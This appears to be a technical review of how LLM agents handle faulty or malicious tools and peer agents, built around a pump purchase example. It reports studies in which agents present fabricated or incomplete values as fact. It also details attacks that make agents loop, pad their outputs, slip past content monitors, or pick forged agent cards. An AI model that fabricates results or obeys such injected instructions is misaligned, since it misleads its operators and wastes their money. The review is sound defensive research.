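Agents are more likely to report a failure honestly when a tool denies them access. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), agents that received a "permission denied" error honestly reported that they could not get the data in 78.1% of runs. They reached the right answer in only 6.6%, partly because the test stopped them from changing the permissions. When they were allowed to change them, the best model's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. An agent usually can't change permissions on another company's service,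 so if the payment API refused a request, the order would probably stop and the buyer would get an accurate explanation.

### Quiet failures

When Kraishan's layer returned a false value, the agents' detection rate fell to 58.8%. The layer changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, but kept the reply in its usual format. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call succeeded normally, so some of the apparent detection may be general caution.

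The reasoning models were no safer than their non-reasoning counterparts. They detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often. The detection gap was clearest in the Qwen family, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a general pattern. When Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking two of the models to check each result, their detection of quiet failures barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

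To produce these rates, a separate model read the agents' responses and judged whether they had noticed the fault, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as missing it. The judge agreed with a human on 85.9% of the trials that both coded, which is good enough to support a gap of more than 30 points.

Agents still reached the expected final state in 60.4% of trials with a false value, close to the baseline. Kraishan cautions against finding this reassuring, because a false value that an agent only reads can change its report without changing the environment. In the pump order, the price determines a payment, so a false price could change the amount paid as well as the report.

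In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested a wider range of quiet failures. Their software records a normal run, then replays it with one tool response altered, so any difference should come from the fault. They wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types and tried them on five agents. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, while the weakest, which used Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77.

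The differences between types of fault are more informative than the ranking of agents. The agents averaged 8.6 to 10 passes out of 10 on timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed formats, but 4.2 to 5.2 on stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results. Empty results were the hardest. For example, an empty list of delivery restrictions could mean there are none or that the service failed to return them.

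In one scenario, a user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three of the five agents still presented the figure as current, while the other two gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. An attacker who also changed the year would have removed the clue that the figure was out of date.

Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10, but left its score on stale data at 3 or 4 because a stale reply contains no error to trigger a retry. Retries also raised the score on refused permissions from 3 to 10, but only because the test altered a single call, so the second attempt received the genuine reply. An attacker could refuse the second attempt too. Mazumder and Lia wrote the quiet scenarios themselves and say their findings on them should be treated as a hypothesis,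 but Kraishan's results with different tasks and models support it.

### How agents end up with fabricated answers

Kaynar and colleagues studied how tool faults affect an agent's final answer. They gave agents eight tools that worked on real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. They injected nine types of fault, some of which cleared on half of all retries while others persisted. They tested four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) in 2,100 runs with a fault.

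Each final answer was graded as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A fabricated answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. "Fabricated" is a strong word for some of these answers, such as those that result from correct arithmetic on incomplete data. In one case, a truncated file gave an agent only half the rows, and the agent reported $32,000 as the total revenue across all of them. The real figure was $48,750.

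| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial response | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Models also differed in how often they fabricated answers, with DeepSeek doing so in 5.5% of runs and the smaller Llama in 25.9%. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek, but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model about 4%. Kaynar and colleagues emphasise that the fault type explained 1.6 times as much as the model, but most of the variation came from something else.

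The researchers call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data when it first arrives and builds an answer on it. Another possible explanation is that agents invent an answer after repeated failures, but agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a truncated reply contains no visible error to retry, so runs with truncated replies count as low-retry whatever the agent does.

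A more controlled test changed only the reply to the affected call. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16% after an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the content of the reply affects how often agents fabricate, although the smaller Llama model fabricated almost as often after a denial as after partial data.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed the models' written step-by-step reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less, because Kraishan compared models that developers had trained differently, not the same models with and without written reasoning. Some reasoning can help an agent question a result even if more reasoning doesn't.

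An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7%. It helped most when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool returned a partial response, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents didn't know anything was missing.

### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its final answer, the monitor also ran up to four checks:

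1. **Grounding:** Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
2. **Surface:** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. **Recomputation:** For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding check can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in the raw data.
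4. **Drift:** In the remaining cases, the model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

After an objection, the agent could revise its answer and resubmit it once, so a mistaken objection did not necessarily ruin a correct answer. The reliance on code also came from experience with an early version, which asked a model whether each answer was fabricated and rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

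The full monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, theшares were 54.7% and 13.4%. The gains were uneven, since Claude Haiku fabricated less but also lost 5.7 percentage points of correct answers. The monitor also added substantial overhead, averaging 6.4 extra model calls for a run in which the agent took 11 steps.

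The monitor helped least with partial responses, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It began supervising only after an error, and in 224 of the 324 runs with partial responses it never acted. The code checks have a more basic limit, since they can't catch a wrong total calculated from truncated rows if the total matches those rows.

### One false price

Suppose the true price of each pump is $400, and an attacker who controls the supplier's price API reports $480. This is a 20% increase, the smallest change to a number in Kraishan's tests. The order then proceeds as follows:

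1. The price API returns $480 with the correct specifications (call 1). The tax category and freight quote depend on the specifications, so they remain correct.
2. The API locks the price and returns a quote number for 200 pumps at $96,000 instead of $80,000 (call 2).
3. The tax plugin calculates tax on the locked price (call 4). At a rate of 10%, the tax is $9,600 instead of $8,000.
4. The payment API authorises and collects $105,600 plus freight (calls 7 and 8). The manufacturer has overpaid by $17,600.

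Every call succeeds, and the tax plugin and payment API work correctly. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor would probably accept the result because the price appears in a tool output, the total matches the quantity and price, and the agent has answered the buyer's request. To catch the error, the agent would need data from a source the attacker does not control, such as the manufacturer's product database.

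If the price API had returned an error at call 1, the order would have stopped before any money moved, and the buyer could have phoned the supplier. That failure would have cost much less than the overpriced order, but a dashboard that counts errors would record it and miss the overpriced order.

### When a whole service fails

Iannillo and colleagues tested agents under harsher conditions with MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. To choose realistic faults, they used a model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects, then reproduced the mix of reported problems. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, 19% were faulty content without an error, and 10% were delays or hangs. Most of the faults were permanent.

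The experiment tested two sizes of gpt-oss (20 billion and 120 billion parameters) with each of three agent stacks, the software that runs the agent's loop. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with an injector that changed nothing, and with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score, assigned by another model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

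The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and stack, so the usual outcome was a worse answer rather than a crash. After a fault, agents on one stack switched to a different tool 68% of the time. On the other two stacks, they stopped calling tools and gave a final answer in 44% and 49% of cases. That answer could be an admission of failure or information from the model's training data, and a price from training data would be little use for the pump order.

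The larger model was no more resilient than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their normal scores, though the uncertainty allows a modest difference in either direction. With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults. Both models come from one family, so the result doesn't show that size never helps, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger model will cope better.

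Each task used a single MCP server, and a permanent fault affected every later tool call. This resembles an attack on the only service an agent uses. In the pump order, an attacker might control one of four services, so the fall in scores could overstate the damage from a single compromised plugin.

A failure at the model provider can affect much more of the workflow than the failure of a single tool. If the purchasing agent makes one tool call at a time, it needs at least nine replies from the model, one for each of the eight calls and one for the final message. AgentChaos, which Tan and colleagues described in 2026, injects faults at the interface to the model provider. Woo and colleagues report that the largest resulting drop in the share of tasks agents solved on their first attempt was 50 percentage points. A fault at this interface can alter the agent's choice of tool as well as the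 data it reads, and a backup tax plugin doesn't help if the model that would call it is unavailable.

### When a fault-injection test supports its conclusion

An agent that pays $480 for a $400 pump has ignored evidence only if it had evidence that the price was wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that many evaluations don't make this distinction clear. To show that an agent relied on false data despite contrary evidence, a test must establish that the agent could see the evidence before it first used the data. The evidence must also come from a source with enough authority, concern the same item and time, be unaffected by the fault, and be sufficient to contradict the false claim.

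A signed contract that fixes the price until December would meet this standard, but last month's price of $400 in the manufacturer's database would not, because prices change. If the agent reads the contract before it locks the price, it has the evidence in time. If it reads the contract after paying, the evidence comes too late, and if it never reads the contract, it has no evidence in that run.

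He and colleagues applied this test to 1,191 runs with injected faults, using five agent configurations on simulated retail and airline tasks. In one fault, the airline's system confirmed a change to a reservation without making it. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs:

| When contrary evidence became visible | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
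|---|---|
| Before the agent first used it | 17 |
| After the agent first used it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

All 101 runs show that a false confirmation can spread into an agent's work. Only 17 support the stronger claim that agents relied on it despite contrary evidence. The other 84 may still reflect poor judgement, since the agents could have checked sooner, but they don't show agents ignoring evidence they had already read.

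Agents sometimes overlook evidence they already have. In another fault, He and colleagues changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, but agents relied on the false return date in all 149 runs in the main analysis.

The researchers also distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence about the reservation came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false confirmation by the end. This shows that the agent revised its belief, but not that it undid anything. The purchasing agent could likewise admit that the price was wrong after $105,600 had left the manufacturer's account.

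By this standard, we can't blame carelessness for all of the 41% of false values that agents missed in Kraishan's results. Some false values contradicted something the agent could see, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, but others may not have. In the census scenario, the agent had enough information to notice the problem, because the reply included the year and the user had asked for the latest figure.

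### Accidental and chosen faults

Most of these experiments inject faults at random or on a fixed schedule. Iannillo and colleagues exclude intelligent attackers and acknowledge that such an attacker could do more damage than they measured. The results are better evidence about which faults are dangerous than about how often an attack would succeed.

How often agents fabricate answers depends heavily on the type of fault. Kaynar and colleagues' agents did so in 17.3% of runs across all nine faults, but in 38.3% of runs with partial responses. For DeepSeek, the most reliable model, the rate rose from 5.5% to 27.2%. An attacker who always sent partial responses would get the higher rates without tailoring them to the task.

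The timing of a fault also matters. Each of Kraishan's trials had one fault, usually early, and 42.1% of the faults occurred at the first or second step. An attacker who controls the payment API could instead wait until call 8, when the freight is already booked and a missing confirmation leaves the agent unsure whether it has paid.

An attacker can also make a false value harder to notice by keeping it close to the true one. A price of $412 instead of $400 would cost the manufacturer an extra $2,400 before tax and could easily pass for a normal price change. Kraishan did not test changes that small, so the detection rate for them is probably lower than 58.8%.

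The attacker may also be able to falsify the evidence. He and colleagues ran 56 pairs of runs with the false airline confirmation. In each pair, one run had a reservation record that contradicted the confirmation, and the other had a record altered to agree with it. Agents relied on the confirmation in 47 runs with the contradicting record and in all 56 with the altered one. Someone who controls the supplier's price API could also falsify the check on the pump order, because the agent would receive $480 again if it asked the API to confirm the price.

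## Endless loops and inflated costs

An attacker who controls a dependency can cause resource amplification, in which an agent uses far more tokens, time or money than its task requires. The workflow may still produce the correct result. Tokens are fragments of text, often parts of words, by which model providers measure and bill usage.

The tax plugin in the pump order could cause this in four ways:

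| Mechanism | What the plugin returns | Why the cost rises |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to repeat | Text that tells the agent to run its last action again | The agent obeys until it reaches a limit on its steps |
| False progress | A notice that one stage is complete and the next needs another call | The agent treats each call as a step towards the answer |
| Provoked retry | An error that a corrected request would seem to fix | The agent changes the request and calls again |
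| Retained output | The right tax rate inside a very long report | Every later model call includes the report |

### Instructions to repeat an action

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, tried to make agents fail without asking them to do anything obviously harmful. Most of their tests used an emulator, in which a language model generates replies in place of real tools. Across 144 test cases, agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo failed 15.3% of their tasks without an attack. Adding an instruction to repeat the previous action many times raised the failure rate to 59.4%. The same attack raised the rate from about 10% to 88.1% for Claude 2 and from about 10% to 32.1% for GPT-4.

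These rates say little about malicious dependencies, because the instruction came at the end of the user's own request, where an agent expects to find its orders. The researchers also built two working agents, one that handled Gmail and one that analysed data files in CSV format, and tried the loop instruction in two places:

| Where the loop instruction appeared | Gmail agent | CSV agent |
|---|---|---|
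| The user's request | 90% | 85% |
| An incoming email or data file | 20% | 0% |

The researchers suspect that the Gmail agent was easier to mislead because its job is to read messages and act on them. An email that asked for a specific wrong action succeeded 60% of the time, three times as often as the loop attack. An order to repeat the last action has no obvious connection to the task, which probably makes it easier to ignore.

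In another experiment, the attacker controlled one agent and used its messages to disrupt a second. The loop attack succeeded in 30% of tests when both were Gmail agents, and in 80% when a CSV agent passed its results to a Gmail agent. The CSV agent had ignored every loop instruction in its data files, but it could still pass one on when the attacker controlled it. In the pump order, an attacker who controlled the freight company's agent could use it to send a loop instruction to the purchasing agent.

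All three models are long out of date. The agents also judged whether they had completed their own tasks, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. Each loop ended when the agent reached its maximum number of steps, so the usual result was a failed task rather than an unlimited bill.

### False signs of progress

A notice of progress gives the agent a reason to continue. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned ordinary MCP servers into malicious ones mainly by changing the text the agent reads. The tools kept their names and functions, and the servers still returned the correct answer in the end. An attack proceeds as follows:

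1. The agent calls the tool for an ordinary reason, and the server replies that the request has several stages.
2. For each stage, the agent has to call the tool again and include a long piece of filler, which the model must write out.
3. If the model shortens the filler, the server returns an error and asks for the same stage again.
4. After a set number of stages, the server returns the genuine answer and the agent completes the task.

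Zhou and colleagues express the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem:

maximise E[C] subject to P(success) ≥ p_min.

C is the number of output tokens the model writes during the task, and E[C] is its average over the requests that reach the tool. P(success) is the probability that the agent completes the user's task, and p_min is the lowest value the attacker will accept. Without this constraint, the server could withhold the answer forever, but the operator would soon notice and disconnect it. When an attack satisfies the constraint, the operator still gets correct answers and has little reason to investigate before receiving the bill.

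The researchers used a tree search to find effective wording. A second language model made one small edit at a time, and the program explored the versions that did best in trial runs. With the model Qwen-3-32B on one benchmark, wording that the researchers wrote by hand raised output from 638 tokens per request to 37,425, though the attack worked and the answer was correct in only 51.3% of cases. The optimised wording raised those figures to 65,273 tokens and 80.5%.

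The tests covered six models and 464 requests from two public benchmarks. The largest increase in output was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, whose average on one benchmark rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The attack worked and the answer was correct in 78.2% of those cases, compared with a normal success rate of 83.8%. The smallest increase was about 66-fold, for Seed-32B, which produced more tokens than Mistral Large under attack (85,037) but also normally produced more (1,298). The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on the length of a model's normal output.

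The attack can reach these totals because it spreads the model's output over several tool calls. The researchers limited each model response to 16,384 tokens, so an attack on a single response could not have exceeded that length. Six tool calls raise the limit to about 98,000 tokens.

The attack also slowed other work on the same hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload alongside it on a machine with eight graphics processors. The workload's output in tokens per second fell by 35% to 66%, depending on the model and benchmark, and by about half on average. The attack's long conversations filled 35% to 74% of the memory that the system reserves for text in progress, up from less than 1% in normal use. This matters most to a company that runs its own model, because one compromised tool could slow every agent that shares the machine.

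Three monitors each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. One asked the model whether its own behaviour looked suspicious enough to abort, and the other two were separate models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, that judged the full record of each session. The two judge models check for unsafe content, and a request for the next stage of a tax calculation contains none. The result is good evidence that content monitors miss this kind of attack, but a simple comparison with normal token use would almost certainly detect a rise from 87 to 57,255 tokens. Zhou and colleagues recommend defences that compare an agent's behaviour with a normal baseline.

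The other results come from a simulation, which limits what they show about real products. The researchers used a modified agent framework with fixed tool replies, and each request needed only one tool. The agents had no other tools they could use to find a shortcut, and no user was watching the repeated calls.

### Errors that provoke retries

An error can keep an agent working even without a claim that the task is progressing. In Kraishan's tests, agents sometimes called the same tool repeatedly after a timeout. An attacker can encourage this by returning an error that appears to be the agent's fault, such as a message that a date is in the wrong format.

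Zhou and colleagues' server used errors in this way to enforce the filler. A rejected request didn't count as a completed stage, so a model that kept making the same mistake would never reach the answer, and the cost attack would become a stall.

Each retry sends the whole conversation through the model again. If the conversation already contains 50,000 tokens, ten retries add at least 500,000 input tokens. An operator can't treat every rejection as an attack, since legitimate APIs routinely reject badly formed requests.

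None of these experiments measured how much retries alone add to the cost. The false-progress attacks combined retries with extra stages and long outputs, so the evidence that retries inflate costs is weaker than the evidence for the other mechanisms.

### Outputs that the operator pays for again

A tool's output can cost money long after the call that produced it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied what happens when an agent's program keeps each output in the prompt, as Codex does, and sends it to the model again at every later call. If the opening prompt has P tokens, each tool output has T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls, the total input is

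N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2.

The first term counts the opening prompt, which the program sends N times. The second term counts the first output N − 1 times, the next one N − 2 times, and so on. Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the second term. An attacker who controls the tool chooses T, and can also raise N by giving the agent a plausible reason to call it again.

Tool outputs are an attractive target because they persist across rounds. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) proposes a pricing scheme for long conversations in which tool outputs carry over into later rounds, while the customer pays for the model's reasoning only in the round that produced it. The paper notes that charges for old text in an ordinary dialogue level off once the context window is full and the system starts to drop the oldest parts. An agent may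 still need those parts, however, for example if they contain a supplier's quote number.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six families of models through providers' APIs. In the attack sessions, a malicious tool returned plausible results with padding and a reason to continue. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That multiple is a poor guide to the damage because the researchers opened each session with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. The median attack session cost about $0.72, and the most expensive cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. This comparison is rough because only nine ordinary sessions had price data.

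An attacker can inflate total input more by starting with short outputs and lengthening them later. With Llama 3.3 70B, sessions that used this version of the attack had a total input averaging 385.7 times that of the first call. The crudest version averaged 22.6 times, and all nine of its sessions ended within two turns.

The researchers then ran the same tasks under three policies to measure the cost of keeping old outputs. Keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than deleting earlier outputs or replacing them with short summaries. But with deletion, most tasks that needed earlier results failed, and only 2 of 12 succeeded on each of two providers. With summaries, 10 succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other. Ordinary code generated the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

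### The price of one large output

Suppose the tax plugin returns the correct rate inside a 10,000-token report, and the purchasing agent makes 20 more model calls before it finishes. The report adds 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 input tokens. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at July 2026 list prices, which work out to $3 per million input tokens. At that rate, the report adds $0.60 to the cost of the order.

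Providers often cache (store) text they have recently processed and charge less when it is sent again. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the report costs $0.03 in the first of the 20 calls and $0.003 in each of the other 19, for a total of about $0.09. Actual discounts vary, and a provider may charge extra to store the text.

| Plugin's behaviour | Extra input tokens | Without caching | With caching at a tenth of the price |
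|---|---|---|---|
| One 10,000-token output, carried through 20 calls | 200,000 | $0.60 | $0.09 |
| A new 10,000-token output before each of the 20 calls | 2,100,000 | $6.30 | $1.17 |

The second row shows the effect of the formula's N(N − 1)/2 term. Twenty outputs cost more than ten times as much as one, with or without caching. By the last call, they would take up 200,000 tokens, which could fill some models' context windows.

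Sixty cents hardly matters on an $80,000 order of pumps. For a company whose agents process 10,000 small orders a day, the same report would cost $6,000 a day without caching, or about $870 with it.

### Tests on a real assistant and newer models

Dong and colleagues tested a staged process like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* on a complete installation of OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose skill marketplace attackers had abused in early 2026. Their malicious skill disguised the stages as a check that the data were up to date. They ran the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the providers' commercial services.

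With access to ordinary tools, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to generate the filler instead of writing it all out. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, whereas the models in Zhou and colleagues' simulator wrote tens of thousands. The skill still raised total input by 2.7 to 16.4 times, because every stage sent the growing conversation through the model again. In the two successful runs for which Dong and colleagues list the extra steps, the skill never rejected a request, so neither increase depended on forced retries.

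At list prices, the largest attack raised the cost of a request from about $0.02 to $0.29 with Gemini and from $0.19 to $1.01 with Claude. The Claude run also filled the model's context window and failed to return the expected result. These costs are upper bounds, since more than 90% of the input in the heaviest runs came from the cache and would have cost less. The baseline was an ordinary OpenClaw request of a similar kind, so the increases don't separate the effects of the extra stages from those of the long outputs.

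The multiples are much smaller than in the other experiments partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, since the program sends the instructions for every enabled skill with each call. The attack's visibility depended on the interface. A chat window can show the repeated calls, a terminal may replace them with short progress messages, and a scheduled task may show nothing until someone reads the logs.

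*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a tool that returns accurate reports. The victim is a software company that charges customers a fixed subscription and pays for its agent's model calls. A malicious customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background job has finished, then asks the agent to confirm that the job is done before stopping. New updates keep arriving, so the tool keeps reporting that the job is still pending.

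In one test, the agent had to create a channel for a team and post a message. With Qwen3.8-27B, the number of tool calls rose from 5 to 200, the most the test allowed, even though the agent had finished the requested work long before. Five security scanners flagged none of the 22 tools the researchers submitted, which is understandable because each tool made one legitimate check and returned.

The largest increase was 93.9 times, for Claude Sonnet 5, whose API requests rose from 29 to about 2,700 on a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. The test allowed only 60 turns, so the agent must have averaged about 45 requests a turn, most of them without a separate model call. Across five benchmarks of business tasks, Sonnet 5's typical increase was about 4 times, compared with 19 times for Qwen. These figures are not averages for everyday use, because Yu and colleagues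 report selected tasks and, in several cases, the highest counts they recorded.

Under the original request, Qwen never called the tool, so it had no effect. When the request asked the agent to confirm completion, the agent made 5 calls in total if the job had finished and 40 if updates kept arriving. When the tool checked only for updates that existed at the first check, the agent stopped normally after 22 calls.

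*OverServe* assumes a dishonest customer, but an honest buyer could make the same kind of request by asking the purchasing agent not to finish until the freight is booked. If the freight company's agent reported "in progress" indefinitely, the purchasing agent might keep checking until it reached its own limit. The experiment makes this plausible, though it did not include an outside service that lies about its progress.

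| Study | System | Models | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated agent and tool replies | Six older models, mostly open | 658 times the output tokens |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Researchers' own test program, real provider APIs | Mostly older, including GPT-4o | 14,293 times the first call's input |
| Dong and colleagues | Complete OpenClaw installation, real provider services | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4 times the input of an ordinary request |
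| Yu and colleagues | Benchmarks with simulated background jobs | Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.9 times the API requests |

The increases in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks because they have different units and starting points. Only Dong and colleagues used a complete agent product, and only Yu and colleagues used models that were close to current in late 2026. The OpenClaw figures are probably the best guide for an operator who wants a realistic multiple, although they come from a single product with its default tools.

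Caching also makes the added cost harder to estimate. Yu and colleagues found that their attack increased total token use by a median of 8.7 times compared with a clean run. When they counted repeated context only once, the estimated increase was 1.6 times. The increase in the bill probably lies between the two, depending on the provider's discount for cached tokens.

### Why limits cap the loss without stopping the attack

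An operator can limit the tokens or tool calls in each session. Zhou and colleagues tested both limits, and the attack succeeded at a high rate with most models, even when the limits were tight. It used as much of the allowance as possible while still letting the agent return the correct answer.

A limit must be high enough for the longest legitimate task. If a request normally takes 87 output tokens and the limit is 20,000, an attacker can multiply the cost by almost 230 without reaching it. A per-session limit also resets with each new session, so a malicious plugin that handles thousands of orders can waste money on all of them. A limit is still worth setting because the operator then knows the maximum loss per order.

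Tighter limits interrupt legitimate work. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues limited agents to five consecutive turns with tool calls, the limit interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. The pump order needs eight calls, so this limit could interrupt it too.

The researchers had better results with a budget that grew as the agent made progress. The agent started with $0.10 and could spend up to $0.16 once the operator's software verified that it had reached certain milestones. It completed 22 of 24 workflows, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. Claims of progress by the model or a tool did not raise the limit, so a false progress notice would not have helped an attacker. The test used one model, Mistral Small 4, and included no attacks, so it is evidence that the budget permits legitimate work, but not that it resists a determined attacker.

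A sudden jump in prompt size gives an earlier warning than total cost. Zhang, Xia and colleagues set an alarm for growth of more than 10,000 tokens between calls, with a lower threshold for sessions that began with a short prompt. The alarm went off in only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, their full set of limits stopped every one, and the growth alarm usually acted first. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed sessions that grew slowly enough to avoid the alarm. The other limits stopped these sessions, but only after each had cost up to $0.105.

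The researchers also searched 3,830 public MCP code repositories and found signs of such safeguards in only 71. This is weak evidence of how many operators are protected, because the search covered server and connection software, while the host decides whether to keep an output or make another call.

An attacker can also use a spending limit to stop the order. If a padded tax report uses up most of the budget at call 4, the purchasing agent might book the freight at call 6 and reach its limit before authorising the payment. The manufacturer would then have a truck on the way to collect pumps it had not paid for, and the agent's log would show only that the order had exceeded its budget.

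## How one peer agent can stop the others

The freight company's agent can disrupt the pump order in every way a tool can, by returning an error, a false quote or a padded report. As a peer agent, it also has more ways to disrupt the order. A tool answers the call it receives, usually in a fixed format, while a peer writes free text and can make its own requests, such as asking the purchasing agent to resend the order. It can also delegate work to agents the manufacturer has never heard of. *SOK* cites research in which a component with few permissions sent ordinary messages that led another agent to run tools the component could not use itself.

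Agents may also trust what a peer tells them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from groups of agents that write software. A group found a bug in code that had no comments, but when a comment in the same code claimed that the bug had been corrected, the group accepted it and moved on.

### False descriptions that attract work

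An attacker's agent can't hold up work that nobody gives it. Under the A2A protocol, a company advertises its agent with an agent card, a file that it publishes at a standard address on its website. Version 1.0 defines 14 fields, eight of them required, according to Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*. The agent's name, description and list of skills are all in ordinary language. An orchestrator uses the cards as follows:

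1. It gets the addresses of candidate agents from a registry, its own settings or the user.
2. It fetches their cards and puts the text into the model's prompt.
3. The model chooses an agent on the basis of that text.
4. The orchestrator sends the chosen agent the task.

The card can therefore mislead the model before the agent behind it has done anything. An attacker can register a new domain and publish a false card there, or break into a legitimate company's site and replace the real one. The second method is more dangerous because the operator may already have approved that company. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten kinds of falsification, which serve three aims:

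| Aim | Kinds of falsification | Example for the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Win the selection | Instructions to the orchestrator, inflated claims, instructions to an automated checker | A card claims an on-time rate that nobody has measured |
| Misstate abilities | False skills, skills that are harmful only in combination, skills unrelated to the agent's purpose | A firm with no trucks offers delivery by Friday |
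| Escape checks | Lookalike characters, long filler, misleading addresses, missing or contradictory details | Bookings go to an address that resembles the freight company's |

In April 2025, the month Google released A2A, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) described forged cards as a way to hijack tasks. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) later criticised the protocol for having no central verification or enforced chain of trust. Version 1.0 has a field for a digital signature, but signing is optional. A signature can show who published a card and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the freight company can deliver by Friday.

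Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a laboratory test by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's address. Guirao Aguilera's team also probed 36.1 million internet domains to find out what real cards contain, and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its description included a line saying that the agent should be the top recommendation for such tools.

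That card looks more like aggressive marketing than sabotage. But the reviewers judged only the text, so an agent that accepted work and never did it would have passed if its card read normally. The probe would also have missed cards that companies share only through private registries.

### Withholding or delaying work

Once the freight agent has the booking, it can simply do nothing. The best evidence on 2026 models about what happens next comes from a study of accidental faults, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They built groups with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting agents, and ran them on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The 100 tasks included shopping, website administration and software repair. The researchers compared three topologies, or patterns of which agents can send messages to which others:

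- **Sequential:** A planner instructs a worker, whose findings go to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** A supervisor delegates to one worker and checks what comes back.
- **Flat:** The sequential chain has an extra path that carries the worker's findings straight to the final agent.

A program between the agents dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. In total, 15,882 of these faults took effect. The fairest way to measure the damage is to count only tasks that the same group completed without a fault. With faults, the sequential and hierarchical groups failed 96.5% to 97.2% of those tasks, depending on the model, and the flat groups failed 36.8% to 61.6%.

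The benefit of the extra path depended on which message was lost. When the worker's findings were lost on the way to the next agent, the flat groups' success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential groups'. When the original request to the worker was lost, the difference was at most half a point, because the worker had produced nothing to send along either path.

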